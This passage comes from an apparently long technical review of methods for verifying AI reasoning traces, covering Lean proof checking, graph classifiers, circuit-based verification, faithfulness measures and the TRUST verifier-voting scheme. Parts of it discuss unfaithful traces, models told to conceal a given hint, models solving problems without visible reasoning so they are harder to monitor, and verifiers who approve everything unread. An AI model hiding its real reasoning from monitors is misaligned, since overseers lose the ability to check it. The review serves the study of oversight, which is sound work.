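If the store were divided among several verifiers, they would miss some contradictions. For example, if Adam must be the doctor, the teacher or the engineer, then "Adam is not the doctor", "Adam is not the teacher" and "Adam is not the engineer" are consistent in pairs, but not all together. For a finished trace, it might be better to run the conditional checks in parallel and then test all the claims together. This last test would take little time for a puzzle grid, because updating the grid is much faster than calling a model, but it could take longer for richer kinds of logic.

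### Proof outlines with gaps

Lean can check much richer arguments than a puzzle grid allows, but a single bad line can make it reject an otherwise good proof. To keep the good parts, a writer can put the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean then provisionally accepts the unproved statement and checks the rest.

*From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MathEye, a system that uses Lean's "sorry" placeholder for missing proofs. In one example, a model's draft includes a lemma that c + a ≤ c + b whenever a ≤ b, and uses it to prove the main theorem, that 1 + a ≤ 1 + b. The lemma is true, but the draft's proof of it uses the wrong library theorem. MathEye replaces the failed proof with "sorry", and Lean confirms that the main theorem follows from the lemma, so only the lemma still needs a proof.

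MathEye first replaces the smallest block of the proof that contains the error and runs Lean again. If the error remains, its source may be in the surrounding argument, such as a missing assumption, so MathEye replaces the next larger block and continues outward until Lean accepts the outline. Replacing the whole proof at once would also remove the error, but it would discard the model's division of the problem into lemmas.

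Each gap becomes a separate goal with its own list of assumptions, so several provers could work on the gaps at the same time. The checks on an outline with gaps are conditional, so the outline doesn't prove its conclusion until every gap is closed. In the x² = 3x example, one gap would be the false statement that x is positive or negative, and Lean would accept everything else.

MathEye asks people, in ordinary mathematical language, about the remaining gaps. It uses a dependency graph to choose a small set of statements from which the rest of the proof follows. On 30 theorems from graduate-level exams, this reduced the number of questions from 416 to 187, and MathEye completed 28 proofs. Five automated systems without human help solved nine between them. However, MathEye records each "yes" as an assumption for later checks, so a careless answer can put a false premise into the proof.

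### LeanSide's errors on students' steps

When Lean accepts a proof, the translated statement follows from its assumptions. But a model may fail to find such a proof because the statement is false or because the model didn't search well enough, so false alarms are harder to avoid than false passes.

*LeanSide* turns each assertion in a student's proof into a separate Lean lemma, which a model then tries to prove. Experts reviewed its verdicts on 137 proofs from a linear algebra course. Of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully, it wrongly rejected 40, or 4%. Some of these steps came from unusual approaches that its library of lemmas did not cover. In others, the student had not stated what kind of object a symbol stood for. For example, if a student writes P = UΣV without saying that the letters are matrices, LeanSide might translate them as real numbers.

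These errors had a larger effect on whole proofs. LeanSide reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs, or 20%.

One wrong step passed because LeanSide classified it as a known fact that the student was repeating. LeanSide treats such statements as assumptions and does not verify them, so it can miss a false premise.

The count of one false pass leaves out 22 wrong steps that LeanSide mistranslated, often by correcting the student's mistake. If Lean accepted all 22, the system missed 23 wrong steps.

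### When Lean checks a different argument

A model can also replace an entire argument with a better one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted this proof of the theorem, so the check didn't reveal the error in the original.

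Bastounis and colleagues found smaller differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem, but not this version of the lemma. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs its own review, but they do not claim it is wrong. The difference hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal for a verifier of reasoning traces, which is supposed to check the written argument.

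A model has less opportunity to substitute an unrelated proof for the written reasoning when it translates one step at a time, as *Safe* (2025) does with Lean, than when it writes a complete proof. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tried training a model to write a full Lean proof after each trace. Only 13.77% of these proofs passed on one set of logic problems, and 4.35% on a harder set. Those that passed were typically a single command that had little to do with the written steps.

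Statements are also difficult to translate, even without their proofs. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier project, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of the Lean statements with valid syntax failed a check of their meaning. One recurring error, according to *FormaTheoria* (2026), is to move part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions. This makes the theorem easier to prove, so Lean gives no warning. In *FormaTheoria*, a separate model therefore reviews each translation without having seen the translator's work in progress.

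Another safeguard is to translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. In *FMC* (2025), models do both the translation and the comparison. LeanSide shows the student a version written by a model that has seen only the Lean code. The students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations, so they noticed most of the changes to their own reasoning. A reader checking a model's trace may find this harder, because they didn't write the reasoning.

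## Predicting errors from the shape of the graph and from model internals

The methods so far evaluate a trace by checking its parts, but a classifier can evaluate the whole graph at once. Researchers collect traces whose final answers are known to be right or wrong, turn each trace into a graph, and train a neural network to predict whether the answer is right. The network outputs one probability for the whole trace and does not identify faulty steps.

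### How a graph attention network reads a trace

Each step starts with a list of numbers, such as its position in the trace, its count of incoming and outgoing arrows, or a numerical summary of its text. In each layer of the network, a step's new list is a weighted average of its own numbers and those of the steps with arrows leading into it:

hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ W hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is the list for step j, W is a matrix that the network learns, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weight αⱼᵢ, called attention, sets how much step j counts in the average for step i. The network computes it from the two steps and the type of arrow between them, and the weights in each step's average add up to 1.

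Suppose each step in Ana's sum starts with one number, its count of incoming arrows, so the four steps start with 0, 0, 2 and 1. With equal weights, and leaving out W and σ, the first layer changes step 3 to (2 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67 and step 4 to (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The second layer changes step 4 to (1.5 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 1.08, which also reflects steps 1 and 2 because their numbers have passed through step 3. After the last layer, the network averages over all the steps and converts the result into a probability that the final answer is right.

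If step 2 had read 2 × 3 = 5, the arrows and every number in this calculation would be the same. The shape of the graph doesn't reveal the omission in x² = 3x either, because two cases lead to a conclusion there, just as in a sound proof that treats even and odd integers separately. From shape alone, a network can learn only that some shapes are more common in traces that fail.

### LCoT-GV and AtomGraph

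In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) gave the network the text of the steps as well as the arrows. Their program cuts a trace at eight common marker words. For each new step, it uses a small language model to judge whether earlier passages entail or contradict the step, then draws at most three entailment arrows and two contradiction arrows.

They trained and tested the network on 8,000 traces, 2,000 from each of four benchmarks, half of them with wrong answers. The label records only whether the final answer was right, so a trace that reaches the right answer through a false step counts as a success, even though Guo and colleagues found unsound reasoning in half of the solutions with correct answers that they graded.

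The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four methods: a classifier that uses only trace length, LCoT2Tree (an earlier method that turns the trace into a tree), LCoT-GV, and a version of LCoT-GV that uses structural numbers instead of the text.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.1 / 80.8 / 69.9 / 47.8 | 75.8 / 77.6 / 70.6 / 52.3 |
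| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.1 / 70.4 / 76.8 / 56.7 | 62.1 / 68.6 / 79.9 / 51.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.6 / 82.2 / 88.8 / 66.5 | 78.3 / 80.1 / 88.8 / 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0 / 72.4 / 65.4 / 40.7 | 58.0 / 72.6 / 72.4 / 50.3 |

Over these eight results, LCoT-GV averaged 76.6% and LCoT2Tree 75.6%. The paper gives LCoT2Tree an average of 74.7%, which does not match its listed scores. On MATH, LCoT-GV did worse than the classifier that used only the length. Without the text, LCoT-GV was close to guessing except on programming. Contradiction arrows added at most 2.4 points to a model's average.

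Jaulmes and Alam attribute the gains on the science and programming benchmarks to wording that is closer to ordinary prose and so easier for the entailment model to judge. But these two benchmarks also have the fewest questions. GPQA has fewer than 600, so its 2,000 traces must include several attempts at the same question, and the paper does not mention keeping such attempts together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If attempts at a question ended up in both sets, a network that reads the text could learn which questions the models usually get wrong.

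Karmore's *AtomGraph* also combines text with structure in a graph attention network and reports an F1 score of 75.9% on GSM8K. According to the abstract, this is 386% better than chain and tree baselines. That would put the baselines at roughly 16%, far below the 50% that coin tosses would score on a balanced test set, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of graphs. The trained network gave more weight to calculations than to other reasoning steps (0.70 against 0.48 on average), as expected for school arithmetic.

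### Structures that go with failure

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the structure reveals without the text. Its method, CoT2Graph, also cuts traces at marker words. On 545 GPQA traces averaging 62 steps, 91.5% of the pieces matched the boundaries chosen by a stronger model, GPT-5 Mini. Nearly all the others combined steps that GPT-5 Mini had separated.

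Llama 3.1 8B then examines every pair of steps, up to 1,891 pairs for a trace of 62. It gives each connected pair a strength from 0 to 10 and one of five labels:

- An inference arrow leads from a premise to a direct consequence.
- A background arrow supplies knowledge or an assumption.
- An observation arrow leads to a comment on the earlier step.
- A meta-reflection arrow leads to a step that plans or checks the reasoning.
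- A repetition arrow connects two statements of the same content, which the program merges into one node.

On a sample of 95 pairs, Llama's labels agreed with the majority vote of two people and a Claude model 85.3% of the time. Three of the 19 pairs that Llama had marked as unrelated were related according to the majority vote. Most pairs in a long trace are probably unrelated, so this error rate could leave many arrows out of the graph.

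The network predicted whether the final answer was right with 64.8% to 70.5% accuracy for three small reasoning models. This was 1.8 to 2.5 points better than LCoT2Tree and 3.4 to 7.8 points better than using length alone. For the model with the highest score, averaging the same numbers without passing them along the arrows gave 68.4%, so the connections added about two points. Hiding the inference label lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, but hiding the differences between all the labels lowered it by only 4.4, which suggests these comparisons are noisy.

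To find which steps the predictions depended on, the researchers looked for a small set of steps in each graph that was enough to preserve the prediction. When the network correctly predicted success, these steps were mostly in the first fifth to quarter of the trace, where the model restated the problem and divided it into parts. When it correctly predicted failure, they were nearer the middle and often had many incoming arrows. Banfi and colleagues call steps with many incoming arrows "overloaded synthesis steps" because they merge several lines of reasoning at once. This analysis explains the network's predictions, but it does not show that the merging caused the errors.

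They also report that faulty steps came before one of their own prerequisites about 7% more often than correct steps did. Llama draws arrows only from earlier text to later text, so this can happen only when merging repeated steps creates a cycle. Some of these "skipped" prerequisites may therefore be places where the model restated an earlier result.

A second network predicted which steps were faulty from the structure of the graph. It found only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had labeled as wrong or unsupported, but about two thirds of the redundant ones. Redundancy depends on how a step relates to others, whereas a wrong calculation, like the one in Ana's sum, doesn't change the arrows between steps.

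### Difficulty, style and transfer

Hard questions tend to produce wrong answers and long traces with many retries, so a network trained on many questions may learn to recognize hard questions rather than bad reasoning. In Banfi and colleagues' tests, trace length alone predicted the outcome with up to 65.9% accuracy. Failed traces also tend to be longer, so their late steps have more previous steps to draw on.

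One of their experiments controls for question difficulty by having the network choose among five attempts at the same question. A 7-billion-parameter model made the attempts for each of 600 questions from MMLU-Pro. Random choice gave 43.2% correct answers, the network 54.5%, and a perfect choice would have given 68.3%. The network also did better than a reward model that scored each answer (50.8%) and one that scored each step (47.1%), but it had the advantage of training on other traces by the same 7B model, while the reward models were general ones. Combining the network's score with a measure of the model's uncertainty raised the result to 56.1%.

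That advantage matters because models differ in how they write. The researchers trained the network on one model's traces and tested it on another's. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, on which guessing gets about 50.

| Trained on | Tested on DeepSeek 7B | Tested on DeepSeek 14B | Tested on MiMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
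| DeepSeek 14B | 57.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| MiMo 7B | 60.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |

On MiMo's traces, the network did little better than guessing, even after training on MiMo. Its 64.8% accuracy there probably came largely from predicting the more common outcome. The two DeepSeek models learned from the same teacher model, yet a network trained on one still scored lower on the other. These results give no reason to expect that a pattern learned from small 2025 models will work on a current model without new training data.

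### Graphs of the model's internal activity

The written trace is only the output of a computation inside the model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a method that looks for signs of error in that computation.

They first replaced one component in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a trained substitute that does roughly the same calculation using a few active features at a time. Some features correspond to recognizable ideas, such as multiplication. For each step of a trace, a program then worked backward from the model's output to the features and input words that most influenced it. Each written step therefore has its own graph, in which an arrow means that one feature affected another, not that one claim justifies another.

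A classifier predicts whether each step is correct from statistics about its graph, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they connect. The table gives the AUROC for telling faulty steps from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | CRV | Best other method | CRV trained on one of the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.46–0.62 |
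| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.55–0.70 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.44–0.57 |

To catch 95% of the faulty steps, CRV had to flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. The methods it was compared with used the model's output probabilities or simpler measurements of its internal activity. None read the step and judged it, so the results don't show whether CRV would beat an ordinary verifier. For the Boolean and arithmetic expressions, a simple program had already supplied perfect labels.

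Training on all three tasks together brought the GSM8K score back to 0.71, but training on one task transferred poorly to another, so errors in different kinds of reasoning evidently leave different traces inside the model. The pattern of connections added little, as with CoT2Graph. Leaving it out lowered the arithmetic score from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered the score to 0.88.

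CRV can point to part of the computation behind an error, which a text verifier cannot do. In one example, the model was asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 without first adding 7. CRV flagged that step, and the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the model again from that point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These are two selected cases, but they are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

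Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as too computationally intensive for practical use. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran CRV on four datasets, and it ran out of memory on two.

### Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer

Suppose a model has memorized that the answer to Ana's problem is 2 dollars and then writes four correct steps leading to it. A verifier should pass the trace because the steps prove the answer, even though they don't explain why the model gave it. Someone who only wants to know Ana's change doesn't need that explanation. But if a model rejects a loan application and writes a valid argument about income, the bank may need to know whether income was the real reason.

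Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, so a faithful trace can still be wrong. When the model wrote 7 × 14 = 98, the text apparently matched its internal computation.

Shen and colleagues try to detect unfaithful traces by building two graphs of the same sentences, one from the internal features behind selected words and one from the model's representation of the displayed text. They treat a large distance between the graphs as a sign of unfaithfulness. Their method agreed with human labels on 69% to 78% of traces across the four datasets, compared with 53% to 74% for a model that judged only the text. But the human annotators could not see the computation, so they relied on visible signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer already chosen.

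Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure faithfulness by hiding parts of the trace from the model that wrote it. A strong language model first extracts a graph of which steps support which. To score step 4 of Ana's sum, they would compare the model's predictions for its wording in three situations: with no earlier steps, with only its premise, step 3, and with all the earlier steps. The change when step 3 appears is dependence that the written argument explains, called D₂. Any further change when steps 1 and 2 appear is dependence that it does not explain, called D₁. The unfaithfulness of the step is the unexplained share:

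D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

They tested the measure by telling a model the answer, adding that an expert agreed with it, and forbidding the model to mention this. The unexplained share for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set of math problems. A hidden outline of the solution raised the unexplained share for the whole trace instead, though on MATH only from 17.7% to 18.9%. The measure moves in the expected direction, but small differences would be hard to interpret for a single trace.

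It also works poorly when the model has remembered the answer. If the model had settled on 2 dollars from the question alone, its prediction of the answer would hardly change as the steps appeared. D₁ and D₂ would both be close to zero, and their ratio would be little help in judging whether the trace was faithful.

Across five models, answers with a higher unexplained share tended to be less certain, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. Neither this share nor the whole-trace share was consistently related to whether the answer was right, so measuring faithfulness cannot replace checking the argument. Liu and colleagues had little success in training models to be more faithful. On MATH, the whole-trace share was 19.7% after their faithfulness training and 19.8% after ordinary training on correct solutions.

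Another approach makes the answer depend on the trace. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains models to write their reasoning as a graph of computations and reports that their answers come from the graph rather than from hidden shortcuts. Its tasks are arithmetic and building graphs, where every step has a definite result.

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

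## Sharing the checks among people and models

Once a trace is a graph, different verifiers can check different parts of it. A program can check the arithmetic, a model the ordinary reasoning, and people the rest. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for companies that want outside checks on their models' reasoning but don't want anyone to see a complete trace, because a rival could use the traces to train a copy of the model. Six months later, a second *TRUST* paper (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) added stricter rules for accepting a trace and a way to repair its faulty parts.

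### Five levels and three kinds of verifier

TRUST arranges a trace in five levels. The examples in the table come from Huang and colleagues' worked problem, the integral of x²eˣ.

| Level | Content | Example | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The problem | Find ∫x²eˣ dx | Model or person |
| Strategy | The overall approach | Integrate by parts twice | Model or person |
| Tactic | A method for carrying out the strategy | Start with u = x² and dv = eˣ dx | Model or person |
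| Step | One piece of reasoning | The formula gives x²eˣ − ∫2xeˣ dx | Model, or a person if the step is hard |
| Operation | One calculation or tool call | ∫2eˣ dx = 2eˣ + C | Program |

A model builds the graph in five stages. It sorts the text into levels, divides each level into nodes and rates their difficulty, draws the arrows, assigns each node to a type of verifier, and assembles the graph. In the last stage, it also checks that the graph has no cycles and that arrows lead from the goal to every node. An arrow can mean that a plan breaks down into parts, that one node depends on another or makes it possible, or that a node confirms or contradicts an earlier one.

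One graph that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 is for a school problem about Marie, a baker saving for a $1,040 cash register. She takes in $80 a day for bread and $72 for cakes and pays $22 in expenses, so her daily profit is $130 and she needs eight days. Of the graph's 14 nodes, seven are to be checked by programs, five by models and two by people. One of the two for people is a passage where the model solving the problem repeats these sums, which a program could have checked. The graph also lacks arrows from the bread and cake sales to their total, and from the total to the profit, so if the total were wrong, the graph would not show that the profit depended on it.

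The definition in the 2026 version would rule out another arrow in Marie's graph, the one from the daily profit, an operation, up to the tactic of dividing the price of the register by it. The definition allows arrows only within a level or downward, from the goal toward the operations. Reasoning often moves up, because a model needs the result of a calculation to choose its next move or state its conclusion.

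### From votes to a verdict

Several verifiers of the same type vote on each node. They all commit to their votes before any of them reveals one, so they can't copy each other. A blockchain records the outcome, and the system pays verifiers who vote with the consensus and fines some of those who don't. Since most nodes are correct, a verifier could approve everything without checking and still usually agree with the consensus. Huang and colleagues suggest catching such verifiers by mixing in nodes with known errors.

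Let k be the number of verifiers for a node. Their verdict is right if at least q of them vote correctly, where q is 0.66k rounded up. Each verifier is malicious with probability ρ and then always votes wrongly, while an honest one votes wrongly with probability ε. The probability p of a right verdict adds up the cases with m malicious verifiers and c correct votes:

p = Σₘ C(k, m) ρᵐ (1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻ᵐ × Σ_(c ≥ q) C(k − m, c) (1 − ε)ᶜ εᵏ⁻ᵐ⁻ᶜ

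Here C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m verifiers out of k. Since each vote is correct with probability a = (1 − ρ)(1 − ε), the double sum reduces to a single one:

p = Σ_(c ≥ q) C(k, c) aᶜ (1 − a)ᵏ⁻ᶜ

Huang and colleagues consider five people, a 10% chance that each is malicious, and a 30% error rate for the honest ones. Each vote is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the panel needs at least four correct votes. Exactly four are correct with probability 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 ≈ 0.29, and all five with probability 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10. The total is about 0.39, although the paper gives 0.847.

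A panel of five people would reject 61% of correct nodes. It would approve only 6.6% of faulty nodes, since at least four people would have to be wrong. A much larger panel would still reject most correct nodes, because about 63% of its votes would be correct and the rule requires 66%. Five models with a 5% error rate would reach the right verdict 97.7% of the time if their errors were independent. The paper assumes that programs are always right.

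To judge the whole trace, TRUST gives each node a weight and accepts the trace if the approved nodes carry at least a share β of the total. If the nodes have weights wₛ that add up to W, and the approved nodes of a correct trace carry a weight of μ on average, then the chance of rejecting that trace is at most

exp(−2(μ − βW)² / Σ wₛ²)

provided that μ is greater than βW. With equal weights and the same mix of nodes, the exponent grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so the bound becomes tiny for long traces. Huang and colleagues recommend a β between 0.55 and 0.75.

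Suppose Marie's 14 nodes have equal weights, β is 0.7, and five verifiers vote on each node that goes to models or people. The system would reject fewer than one in 20,000 correct traces. The human panels would reject most of the correct nodes they judged, but they judge only two of the 14, and the seven nodes checked by programs always pass.

### One faulty step among many good ones

The bound covers only correct traces that the system rejects, so it doesn't limit how many faulty traces get through. A lenient threshold makes both correct and faulty traces easier to accept. In Ana's faulty sum, only step 2 fails a conditional check. If the four steps have equal weights, three quarters of the weight passes, so with β at 0.7, TRUST accepts the trace and its wrong answer. Marie's trace would pass even if the verifiers rejected four of its 14 nodes. The pessimistic rule would reject the trace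 in both cases.

A weighted vote works better for stable arguments, such as those based on a clear majority of drug studies, than for deductions, where one misjudged step can decide the conclusion.

To deal with this problem, the 2026 version also requires that every node on the path from the goal to the final answer pass and that no contradiction remain unresolved. If a node fails, the system marks everything that depends on it as failed. It can then remove the failed nodes, keep the rest and ask the model to rewrite only the missing part, for up to five rounds. This saves a lot of work if the error is near the end, but none if it is in the first step.

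These conditions would catch Ana's error, but the bound no longer applies, because it covers only the weighted total. Both human nodes in Marie's graph lie on the path to the answer. Each has a 39% chance of passing, so the chance that both pass is about 15%, and the stricter rule would reject most correct solutions to this problem before any repair.

Both versions state that the system guarantees correct results when up to 30% of participants are malicious. The voting formula contradicts this for the human panels. If 30% of the people are malicious and the honest ones are wrong 30% of the time, each vote is correct with probability 0.49. A panel of five would then approve 20% of faulty nodes and 18% of correct ones.

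### Tests with small models and 15 students

Huang and colleagues tested TRUST on 200 traces from a collection of professional and academic questions, with each step labeled. The verifiers were small models with at most 20 billion parameters. TRUST judged 72.4% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote, 67.7% for the best single model, and 45.6% when the models had to be unanimous.

To imitate dishonest verifiers, the researchers then flipped a share of the votes.

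| Votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 70.2% | 66.8% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% | 2.6 |
| 15% | 65.8% | 63.4% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 2.0 |

According to the paper, TRUST's lead over a simple majority vote widens as more votes are corrupted, but in its table the lead narrows. With 20% of votes corrupted, TRUST's result varied by 3.8 points between runs, which is more than its lead. The test therefore doesn't show that TRUST resists dishonest votes better than a simple majority.

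Another test measured favoritism between models. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and GPT-OSS-20B wrote traces for 200 questions, and several models judged them. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest accuracy, 60.9%, but its approval rate was 44.4 percentage points higher for its own traces than for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's. TRUST hid which model had written each trace and scored 34.1%, ahead of the three voting methods, which scored 16.9% to 30.5%.

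Huang and colleagues conclude that TRUST avoids a tradeoff between accuracy and bias. However, Qwen-7B alone scored 38.4%, and it had no traces of its own to favor. If each verdict was either pass or fail, random guessing would have scored about 50%, higher than TRUST and every other method except GPT-OSS-20B.

#### Ten grade-school problems

In the only trial with people, 15 doctoral students in computer science checked two models' solutions to ten GSM8K problems. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

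| Method | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single models, whole trace | 0.30–0.50 | 0.486–0.890 |
| Students alone | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| TRUST with the hierarchical graph | 0.89 | 0.074 |
| TRUST with random cuts | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| TRUST with fixed-length cuts, short or long | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Ten problems are too few to establish much. If the scores refer to whole traces, 0.89 could mean four correct detections and one mistake, and 0.77 could mean five correct detections and three mistakes. TRUST and the students could then differ by only two verdicts. School arithmetic also favors a system that includes programs, which don't make addition errors.

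The gap between the hierarchical graph and the other cuts is much larger, but its cause is unclear. All three simpler cuts used GPT-OSS-20B. If that model replaced the students as verifier, the comparison changed both the verifier and the way of cutting. The 2026 version of the paper repeats the scores and mentions 30 human participants, but describes no further trial.

### Building the graph takes longer than checking it

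Verifiers can check the nodes in parallel, but the five stages of building the graph run one after another because each uses the previous one's results. Huang and colleagues report that a stage can take 30 to 90 seconds with GPT-OSS-20B, or 2.5 to 7.5 minutes for all five. A single model takes about 5.2 seconds to judge a complete trace, according to the 2026 version. Even if the node checks took no time, TRUST would take roughly 30 to 90 times as long as a whole-trace check.

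The 2026 version lists 2.1 seconds for building the graph and 7.5 seconds for the whole process without people. It does not explain the drop from the earlier figure. The earlier paper proposed ready-made templates for common kinds of problems and small models trained to split traces, either of which could save time.

At 3 seconds each, the five nodes for models in Marie's graph would take about 15 seconds to check in sequence and 3 seconds in parallel. But if people check even one node, the wait depends on how long they take. The 2026 version allows one to five minutes for human checks in its table of delays and up to 24 hours in its deployment advice. About 90% of traces should need no human, according to the 2026 version, yet each of the four graphs for school problems in the 2025 paper has two nodes for people.

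Huang and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by inviting more verifiers than necessary and counting only the first votes to arrive. This could favor verifiers who read less carefully, especially on the hard nodes that people are there to judge.

### Hiding a trace and checking it

TRUST protects a company's traces by splitting them up. In the 2025 design, each verifier sees only the nodes assigned to it. Huang and colleagues later added the nodes directly above those, so that a verifier also sees the immediate premises. With these, a verifier can check whether a step follows, but can't find a fault that involves distant parts of the trace or something missing from it.

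The TRUST paper's own motivating example requires a view of the whole trace. A model has to calculate a patient's stroke risk by applying eight rules. It gets the right score, 2, but it confuses the patient's age with his weight, skips the rule for ages 65 to 74, infers high blood pressure from a blood test although the notes state it directly, and merges two rules into one. The paper presents these errors, including the skipped rule, as examples of what TRUST can detect. But the skipped rule has no node, so to notice that it is missing, someone has to compare the list of eight rules with the complete trace, and the design prevents individual verifiers from doing so.

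Two of the published graphs show that programs can also miss a misread question. In the problem, Alec is running for class president and wants votes from 45 of the 60 students. Thirty have promised to vote for him, five are thinking about it, and another five agree after he changes his flyers. How many more votes does he need if everyone who said they will vote for him does? One model counts the five who are thinking about it and answers 5, while the other leaves them out and answers 10. Every calculation in both graphs is correct, so programs would pass them all, and only a verifier who reads the question can judge which students to count.

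Huang and colleagues acknowledge that errors spanning several nodes may go undetected when each node looks valid alone, and call this a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. A partial remedy would be for someone trusted with the complete trace to compare it with the question. The model that builds the graph already reads the whole trace, so it could do this without exposing the trace to anyone else. But the company and the public would then have to trust a single verifier, which TRUST was designed to avoid. They already have to trust this model to build the graph, because no verifier will see a sentence it drops.

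Several companies also keep complete traces from their users. *When the Chain Breaks* surveyed seven providers in March 2026.

| Provider | Developers see | App users see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google | A summary | A summary |
| xAI | Nothing | A summary |
| Anthropic | The raw trace | A summary |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | The raw trace | The raw trace |

An outside verifier can still split a summary into steps and check them. But the summary might leave out a faulty step or clearly state an inference that was muddled in the original. The check therefore applies only to the summary, much as a Lean check applies only to the translation.

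### People with graph displays

If one person can see the entire trace, a graph might help them navigate it. *When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a display that marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs from each to the later steps it affects. A second view groups the steps into sections with short summaries. Clicking a suspected error shows its premises or the evidence for and against it, and the original text stays visible beside the diagrams.

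Sixteen people aged 18 to 31, recruited at a university, tried the display in sessions of about 50 minutes. After a guided tour, they examined two traces, one with 97 steps for a long subtraction problem and one for a question about baseball statistics. They were asked to judge whether the reasoning was correct, find the errors and explain the causes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the display an average of 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness, but only 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One participant complained that it was impossible to tell which steps were connected when many lines crossed.

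One participant, a mathematics student, started from the final answer of the subtraction problem and followed the red path back to its source, where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it by one. A dependency graph should make this kind of search easier, since many steps lay between the error and the answer.

The paper concludes that the display works better than plain text, but the study had no group that read plain text. It also didn't measure participants' accuracy or speed. The ratings show that people liked the display and felt able to use it, but not whether it helped them find more errors or find them faster.

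The study did not measure misplaced trust either, though there is reason to expect some. On 13 traces labeled by human annotators, the automatic detector behind the display found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The researchers accept many false alarms, which they expect people to dismiss, because they consider missed errors worse. But the display colors steps green when the detector finds no fault in them. Readers may check a green step less closely than ordinary text, and so overlook errors that the detector missed. To test this, researchers could give the same faulty traces to readers with and without the display and compare how often each group accepts such an error.

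The risk is greater for logical errors. Tests of *ReasoningLens*, another graph display with automatic error marks, measured how well five models produced the marks and graphs, but not whether readers benefited. The best model marked 48% of the planted logical errors and the weakest 26%, so a reader who trusted the marks would miss more than half of them. The models did much better on unsafe content, where the lowest result was 85%.

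In the baseball example, a graph did help someone notice an omission. The model had to find how many times the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had batted that year. A doctoral student saw that a section listing candidates had no connection to the final answer. In one branch, the model gathered facts about the player Roy White and then stopped without comparing him with the others. The graph revealed this gap because the model had started the branch, whereas a candidate the model never mentioned would have had no node.

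## Errors that only a check of the whole argument finds

If the model omits a case, the graph has no node for that case, so the verifier has no step to reject. Other faults can also make the argument fail even though every step looks correct. A local check would often find such faults if the verifier always had to answer one more question, such as whether the cases cover all possibilities.

### Six faults and the duties that would expose them

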